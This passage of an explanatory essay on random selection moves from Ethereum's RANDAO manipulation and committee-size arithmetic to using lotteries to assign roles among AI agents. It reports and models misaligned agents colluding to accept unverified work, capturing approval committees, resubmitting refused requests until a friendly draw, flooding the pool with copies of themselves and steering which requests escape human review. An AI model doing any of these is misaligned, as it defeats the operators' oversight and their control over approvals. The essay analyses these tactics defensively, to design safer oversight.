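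Lido missed a closing slot in 80 epochs, so the researchers checked whether it had gained from those misses. The resulting draws gave it 746 slots, compared with about 752 expected by chance. A service that missed slots on purpose would have received more than expected. This is good evidence against regular manipulation by Lido, but the test could fail to detect a single attack on a valuable block. Tapolcai and colleagues estimate that their attack would require the attacker to miss only about one slot per epoch, which could easily pass for a network fault.

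Ethereum still uses RANDAO. Alpturer and colleagues find that longer epochs would reduce the gain from manipulation, and that large enough fines for missed slots near the end of an epoch could make honest behavior the best strategy. Small operators accidentally miss 1% or 2% of their slots, but these fines would cost them little because most of those misses would fall earlier in the epoch.

A more thorough remedy is to make withholding useless. With a threshold signature, members of a group each hold part of a signing key, and any sufficiently large subset can produce the same signature. A few members who stay silent therefore cannot change the random number. Designers have already used related methods:

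- The public randomness service drand publishes numbers on a schedule. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) uses drand to choose which records to audit and rules out RANDAO because the last proposers can bias it.
- *Distributed Randomness Using Weighted VUFs* (2025) describes a jointly computed random number built on Aptos, a working blockchain. In a test with 112 validators it added only 133 milliseconds.

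A proposal called *Unpredictable RANDAO* would bring threshold signatures to Ethereum. An attacker with the last five slots would then have six results to choose from instead of 32. Nagy and colleagues also suggest a verifiable delay function, a calculation so slow that nobody can know the result until it is too late to withhold a contribution. They warn that its hardware requirements are demanding.

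None of this would hide who wins the draw. *Techreport* (2026), a study of ways to conceal validators' locations, includes secret leader election, which would bring Ethereum closer to Algorand's private draw. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the Tendermint family of networks, says it is also an open question whether those networks can keep proposers unpredictable, using a seed that no single proposer can bias, without sending extra messages.

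### How large must a committee be?

Suppose an attacker controls one-third of a network and needs two-thirds of a randomly chosen committee to force through a false decision. The binomial formula used for panels in earlier sections gives his chance of getting that share. *Part 2* of eth2book, Ben Edgington's guide to Ethereum, applies the formula to that network's committees.

| Committee size | Seats the attacker needs | Chance of getting them |
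|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 2.0% |
| 16 | 11 | 0.40% |
| 32 | 22 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 64 | 43 | 1 in 30 million |
| 128 | 86 | 1 in 180 trillion |

Ethereum can draw 64 committees for every slot, or 460,800 a day. If each has 64 members, the attacker's odds of capturing any given committee are one in 30 million, so he would capture one about every two months. Doubling the committee size to 128 would lengthen the wait to roughly a million years.

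Ethereum's designers wanted an attacker's chance of capturing a committee to be below about one in a trillion. This requires 109 members, and they rounded up to a target minimum of 128. The extra members provide some protection against an attacker who can bias RANDAO or who controls more of the network than expected. With 40% of the network, an attacker's chance of capturing a committee of 128 rises to about one in two billion. This minimum now matters little, because the committees for a slot vote together and are far larger in total.

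Blocking a decision is much easier than forcing one through. If a decision needs two-thirds of the votes on a 128-member committee, 43 members can block it by not voting. An attacker who controls one-third of the network gets at least that many seats about half the time.

Algorand's designers assume that the attacker has at most 20% and use much larger committees. The committee that first votes on a proposal has about 2,990 seats and needs 2,267 matching votes, according to Benhamouda and colleagues. An attacker with 20% would have about 598 of these seats, and honest members would have the other 2,392.

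A simple majority would be unsafe. If the attacker showed one block to half of the honest members and a different block to the rest, each block would get 1,196 honest votes. The attacker's own members could then vote for both blocks, raising each total to 1,794. That is well short of 2,267 but more than the 1,496 needed for a majority, so the committee could approve two contradictory blocks.

The high threshold makes delays more likely. If all the attacker's members stay silent, the honest members will by chance fall short of 2,267 votes about one time in 200. The network can try again with new committees, so one failure does little harm. But Benhamouda and colleagues could not prove a strong guarantee that the current system will keep making progress when the network is unreliable.

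### Why a ticket has to cost something

These calculations assume that an attacker cannot choose how many tickets he gets. On an open network, anyone can create accounts for almost nothing. If 1,000 honest people had one ticket each, an attacker could register 2,000 false names and hold two-thirds of the tickets. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. In Athens, by contrast, officials knew who the citizens were and gave each juror one ticket with his name on it.

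Bitcoin, the first large digital currency, instead makes participants use computing power to race to solve a puzzle, and the winner adds the next block. Registering more names doesn't help, because each name would need its own share of the computing power. But the race uses a lot of electricity and favors specialists with the best equipment. Chen and Micali wrote in 2016 that five groups controlled all the computing power used to produce new blocks.

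Algorand and Ethereum weight the lottery by wealth. In Algorand, every unit of currency is in effect a separate ticket, so someone with 1% of the currency has the same chances whether they keep it in one account or split it among a million.

Weighting the draw by currency stops an attacker from packing the pool with false names, but he can still gain control by buying enough of the currency. Ethereum's deposits are worth about $80 billion, so a third of them would cost about $27 billion at current prices. Gilad and colleagues reasonably see this cost as a protection, but someone who can afford it can take control without bribing anyone or breaking any rules.

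A staking service can gain the same influence without buying the currency, because its customers supply the deposits. Nagy and colleagues put the largest service's share at 28.1%, not far below one-third. If its managers abused that position, they would mostly be risking other people's money. Algorand's draw counts only currency whose owners are taking part, so an attacker can exceed the 20% limit with much less than 20% of all the currency.

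*Proof of Commitment* (2026) proposes weighting the lottery by human effort instead. That would make it harder to gain influence with money or automated accounts alone, though a rich attacker could presumably hire people to do the work.

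## AI agents: assigning roles and powers by lot

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment account. A company can run hundreds of them at once. One agent divides up the work, most of the others do it, some review the results, and a few hold special powers such as approving payments or deleting files. A minority may be misaligned, meaning that their goals conflict with those of the people they should serve, and an attacker may have taken control of others. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed four more incidents of misbehaving agents, involving financial, medical and government data, and flagged two as critical (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

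Abolishing the special roles would make the agents less effective. *DecArena* (Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues, 2026) spread more than 100,000 tools among agents that had no coordinator and could talk only to their neighbours, and recent models struggled to find the tools they needed. Some agent therefore has to coordinate, and some agent or person has to approve. If the same agent always does the job, an attacker knows which one to target. An operator could instead draw the coordinator, the reviewer or a committee of approvers by lot.

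No published experiment seems to have compared lots with other ways of filling these roles when some agents are misaligned. *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of agent groups (not the Tendermint survey with the same short title), describes reassigning roles during a run as less studied. Of the 44 evaluations it examined, 42 kept the group's membership fixed. The case for choosing agents by lot therefore rests on arithmetic and on experiments on related questions.

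### One bad agent in a group

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested six systems, each with one faulty agent, on programming, maths, translation and text-evaluation tasks. Performance fell by 23.7% where agents passed work down a line, by 10.5% where they talked as equals, and by 5.5% in hierarchies, where a higher-level agent compared several answers. But in the hierarchies the faulty agent was always a debater or a solver, never the judge or critic that gave the final answer. The experiment shows that a sound judge can catch a faulty subordinate, so the choice of judge matters more. The models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are now old.

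The damage also depends on how agents communicate. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) reports a test in which one of three agents deliberately gave wrong answers to exam questions. Accuracy fell by 2.9 points when a trained policy chose which agents communicated with each other, and by 10 points in two other systems.

The number of honest votes on a committee matters when agents cannot check the answer for themselves, as with a request to pay an unfamiliar supplier. It seems to matter much less for school maths problems. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), groups of seven language-model agents kept agreeing on answers to such problems with up to six malicious members, while traditional programs coped with two or three at most. This is probably because any competent agent can check a sum for itself, so an honest member does not need allies.

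### Twenty misaligned agents among a hundred

Suppose 20 of 100 agents are misaligned and vote together, and a committee drawn by lot from the 100 approves actions by simple majority. The hypergeometric formula that earlier sections used for small pools gives the chance that most of the committee is misaligned.

| Committee size | Captured in one draw | Captured at least once in 50 draws |
|---|---|---|
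| 1 | 20% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 10.1% | 99.5% |
| 7 | 2.8% | 76% |
| 11 | 0.75% | 31% |
| 21 | 0.015% | 0.75% |

A committee of seven is much safer than a single approver. But if an operator draws a new committee for each of 50 decisions, the chance of getting at least one captured committee is about 76%. If the operator keeps one committee for all 50 decisions, the chance is only 2.8%, but a captured committee would control every decision. The expected number of captured decisions is about 1.4 either way. Redrawing spreads the risk, which helps if each bad decision does limited, repairable damage, but it is the wrong choice if a single bad decision would be a disaster.

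A misaligned agent can also exploit redrawing by resubmitting a refused request, like a litigant who refiles a claim until he draws a friendly judge. It would need about 36 attempts on average. The court's remedy of sending the request back to whoever refused it should work here too.

Irreversible powers, such as deleting backups or changing another agent's permissions, need more than a majority of one committee. If six of the seven members must approve, the chance of capture falls to 0.02% per draw and about 1% over 50 draws. Two misaligned members could then block a good request, and 43% of committees would contain at least two, but wrongly refusing an irreversible action usually only causes a delay. Requiring majorities on two separately drawn committees instead gives a chance of capture of 0.08% per decision and 3.9% over 50 decisions.

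*VeriLLM* (2025) describes a way to check the output of models that run on other people's computers. An attacker may occasionally dominate a small committee, so the design allows a disputed verdict to go to a larger one. Such an appeal protects an irreversible power only if the action waits until the appeal is over. Requiring a human signature as well would be sensible, since even a perfect draw will produce some committees that an attacker controls. These recommendations follow from the arithmetic, and nobody has tested them on working agents.

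The share of compromised agents may also not stay at 20%. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that it can change during a run, as a malicious message passes from one agent to another. If it rises to 40 in 100, a committee of seven is captured 28% of the time.

### A hundred copies of one model

So far, each agent has counted as a separate individual, but many operators will run copies of a single model. If that model has a 20% chance of being misaligned, either all 100 agents are misaligned or none are. The risk is 20% for a committee of any size, and it is still 20% after 50 draws, because every draw selects a copy of the same model. The expected number of misaligned agents is 20, as before, so the average cannot show whether a lottery will help.

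A pool of several models lies in between. Suppose it contains 20 copies each of five models, and each model independently has a 20% chance of being misaligned.

| How the operator draws five members | Captured in one draw | Captured at least once in 50 draws |
|---|---|---|
| By lot from all 100 agents | 12.8% | 65% |
| By lot, one from each model | 5.8% | 5.8% |

If each committee member comes from a different model, a misaligned majority requires three misaligned models, and redrawing changes only which copies serve. Most of the protection therefore comes from the quota rather than the lottery. If copies of the same model do share misalignment, an operator should first consider how many different models are on the committee.

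The second row also assumes that models from different companies go wrong independently, and the evidence on ordinary mistakes is discouraging. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent votes a panel of k judges is worth:

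effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average correlation between the judges' errors, r, was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number would have been worth only about 2.6. The panel got 72.0% of the items right and the best single judge got 71.8%, whereas a panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

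Copies of a model that were trained slightly differently still tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges trained from the same base model with different random seeds had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. *SynthAVE* (2026) found correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, although its panel of 21 judge configurations still did better than any single one. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between different models could beat specially trained checkers on reasoning problems. A mixed panel is therefore useful, but an operator should treat it as equivalent to far fewer independent judges than it has members.

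Nobody knows whether hidden goals are correlated across models the way wrong answers are. They could be less correlated, since companies train their models towards different aims, or more correlated if a common training method produces the same flaw in all of them.

Copies of a model can also act together without conspiring. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment with groups of four copies of GPT-6 Sol. Each copy had to decide, without communicating, whether to join an activity that ideally a third of them would join. When all four saw the same random identification number, 91% of the groups chose unanimously, compared with 19% expected from independent choices, because the copies applied much the same numerical rule to the same number. Misaligned copies may therefore be able to act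 together without the kind of agreement that bribed jurors need.

### Does changing partners stop collusion?

In Abbink's bribery game, redrawing the pairs every round cut corrupt decisions by two-thirds. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports the closest equivalent with language-model agents, and the results were much less encouraging.

In Cahyono's experiment, two agents checked each other's work on computer code and accepted or rejected it. The rules allowed an agent to accept only after reading its partner's complete log, but the log never fitted into the 200-character messages they could exchange. The agents earned points for correct verdicts, so accepting usually earned them points. Cahyono counted an episode as collusion if both accepted anyway. For each of three models, he saved 15 histories once a pair had done this twice, then resumed each history under different conditions.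 To replace an agent, he wiped its memory.

| With the reward still running, collusion formed again within five episodes | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent replaced | 15 of 30 runs | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Both agents replaced | 2 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Collusion still returned in 69 of the 90 runs where the newcomers came from a different model. When the reward stopped, the newcomers never accepted unverified work, but the remaining colluders still did in 56% to 99% of their verdicts, depending on the model. Wiping both memories at that point ended collusion in every history.

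Unlike Abbink's firms, Cahyono's agents did not depend on a partner to return a favour. Each had learned separately that a summary was good enough and carried that habit to the next partner. Rotation should therefore work better against exchanges of favours than against bad habits that agents learn separately. The experiment is a limited test of rotation because Cahyono replaced an agent once instead of redrawing pairs repeatedly, and because waiving an impossible rule is a mild offence.

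Randomness worked better in a model of peer review where the colluders did depend on a bargain. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) examines strangers who agree to seek out and praise each other's papers at a scientific conference. Colluders who combined several tactics succeeded 67% of the time, and a rule against two people reviewing each other barely changed this. When the organisers also assigned reviewers at random, with a cap on the chance of any one pairing, success fell to 31%. Honest reviewers still received papers that matched their expertise almost as well as before, at 96.8% of the best achievable score. Random assignment also made the bargain hard to enforce, because a colluder whose partner failed to review the paper could not tell whether the partner had broken the agreement or had not been assigned the paper.

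### Elections and reputations

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of agents that harvested a shared resource and could exhaust it. It compared elected leaders, fixed leaders and no leaders, but not leaders chosen by lot. Elected leadership improved the groups' welfare score by 55.4% and their survival time by 128.6%. The voters usually picked candidates whose instructions told them to value the group's reward, much as Lierl's villagers in Burkina Faso chose somewhat more generous leaders. A misaligned agent seeking election would presumably present itself as a candidate who valued the group's reward.

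Agents can also capture an election among themselves. In a simulation from *LLM Economist* (2025), three workers elected one of themselves to set taxes. Two of them repeatedly voted each other into the post, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. A yearly draw with equal odds would have given the third worker the post about a third of the time.

Operators could instead rely on each agent's record. *DART* (2026) describes a reputation system tested on 19 honest agents and three malicious ones that behaved well for the first 29 rounds. The system isolated all three malicious agents without wrongly flagging any honest ones. But the malicious agents kept misbehaving after they started, which gave the system something to detect. An agent that misbehaved only once, on an irreversible decision, would have a perfect record until the harm was done. A lottery stops such an agent from using its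 record to get the decision it wants, though it could still be drawn by chance.

Rotation in a fixed order is simpler than any of these. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator* (2026), machines take turns as coordinator so that the system does not depend on one of them. However, an attacker who knows the order can predict which machine to target next.

### The four points of attack

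The pool is probably the easiest place to attack. If agents can create helper agents and the helpers enter the draw, each of the 20 misaligned agents needs to add only three copies of itself. The misaligned side then has 80 of 160 names and captures half of all committees. Open computer networks face the same problem when one participant enters under many names, but an operator who owns the system can remedy it more easily by letting a person or a fixed program decide who enters and by keeping helpers out.

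The agents should not run the draw. In a second experiment, Ezaki and colleagues told four models to send about 1% of customer requests to a human reviewer, choosing at random. Out of 1,008 requests, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose none, Claude Sonnet 5 two and GPT-6 Luna four. GPT-6 Sol chose nine, close to the 1% target, but five of them were among the six requests with the lowest identification numbers. In a repeat it chose 17, all from the lowest 18. A sender who knew this pattern and could pick a number could avoid review, and an auditor who only counted the reviews would not notice. When the researchers supplied a random number with each request, every model followed it in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases. Ezaki and colleagues conclude that trusted code should generate the randomness. A verifiable draw would let outsiders check it. The operator should also compare the list of requests with the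 list of draws, to catch any requests that were left out. Customs staff in Madagascar got around an honest lottery by withholding declarations from it.

Members can also be influenced between the draw and the vote. *Colosseum* (2026) reports that a private channel between two ordinary agents, with no suggestion that they should collude, changed both their messages and how much they gained as a pair. Outsiders may not need a channel, since they can plant text in a document that the committee will read, in the hope that members mistake it for an instruction. An operator can reduce both risks by keeping the members' identities secret, closing their other channels and having them vote before they see one another's votes. The last step also prevents members from correcting each other's mistakes.

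Whoever writes the members' instructions has the most power. One misleading sentence in a shared template reaches every committee, even if the draw is honest. Wording can affect agents' behaviour even when it isn't malicious. Ezaki and colleagues sharply reduced two models' reliance on an identification number by relabelling it as a record's number instead of the agent's own. In Cahyono's experiment, collusion began with a rule that no agent could obey and a reward for disobeying it. When he told the agents that complete logs would now fit, they went back to rejecting faulty work almost every time. An operator who finds agents colluding should probably check their instructions before replacing them.

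### What carries over from human institutions

Unpredictable pairing should also work for AI agents when corruption requires them to make a deal. The operator can also pair agents with reviewers from other model families. This seems wise because *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

Short terms could work even better for AI agents than for people, since an operator can erase an agent's memory when its term ends. The erasure has to be complete. When Cahyono removed one part of the agents' memory at a time, such as their past messages or the reasons for their verdicts, collusion continued in eight of nine combinations of model and missing part. Full erasure also destroys useful experience, and it doesn't remove goals the model learned in training.

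Bagg, Landa and Pevnick's arguments about careers mostly do not apply to AI agents, because an agent on a committee has no prospect of a later job. The nearest equivalent to that prospect is the reward the agent receives in training. The operator controls this reward, so a badly designed one could corrupt every member at once.

A large pool of people makes advance bribery difficult because each person has their own mind and must be bribed separately. But an attacker who finds text that misleads one copy of a model can send it to all the copies with almost no extra effort. If the model is publicly available, the attacker can also test the text in private, with no risk of exposure. A large pool of copies therefore makes advance bribery only slightly harder. I infer this from how copies work, but I can't see what would make it wrong.

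### Competence, and drawing from a vetted pool

A lottery among all agents will sometimes give a difficult job to a weak one. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) notes that a random group is less likely to decide correctly if the draw leaves out competent voters. Even when nobody is left out, a group can be substantially less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer and outvoted those that were right.

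As a rough estimate from those figures, the panel does better than the best model once that model has more than about a 7% chance of being misaligned. This assumes that a misaligned model gets every decision wrong and that the panel is never captured. The threshold would be lower if a misaligned decision did more harm than an ordinary mistake, and higher if the panel's members could be misaligned together. Using the best model seems reasonable for routine work that somebody will check anyway, but a panel makes more sense for approving payments or granting permissions.

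The obvious compromise is mixed selection, which tests candidates for competence and then draws lots among those who pass. *Towards Selection as Power* (2026) proposes something similar for the choices that agents make. One agent scores the candidates but cannot remove any. A separate program, which the agent cannot override, discards the ineligible candidates and chooses partly at random from the rest. The scoring agent must not use the random numbers before they are revealed, or it could adjust its scores to suit them.

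Vetting for competence does not remove misaligned agents, because a misaligned agent can be excellent at its job. It may also make the agents that pass more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An operator who admits only the top scorers could get a panel whose members are better on average but less likely to catch each other's mistakes.

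A better rule might be to set the pass mark no higher than the task requires, then draw one member from each of several model families. If the operator also needs skill quotas, MaxEntropy, the program that de Azevedo and Gölz built for citizens' assemblies, could make the draw as unpredictable as the quotas allow. The operator would have to verify each agent's model family independently, since an agent could lie about it, just as a volunteer can lie about an opinion. Nobody has tried this combination on a pool with known misaligned members. A useful experiment would compare it with a fixed approver, an election and a reputation system, first with copies of one model and then with a mixture of models.
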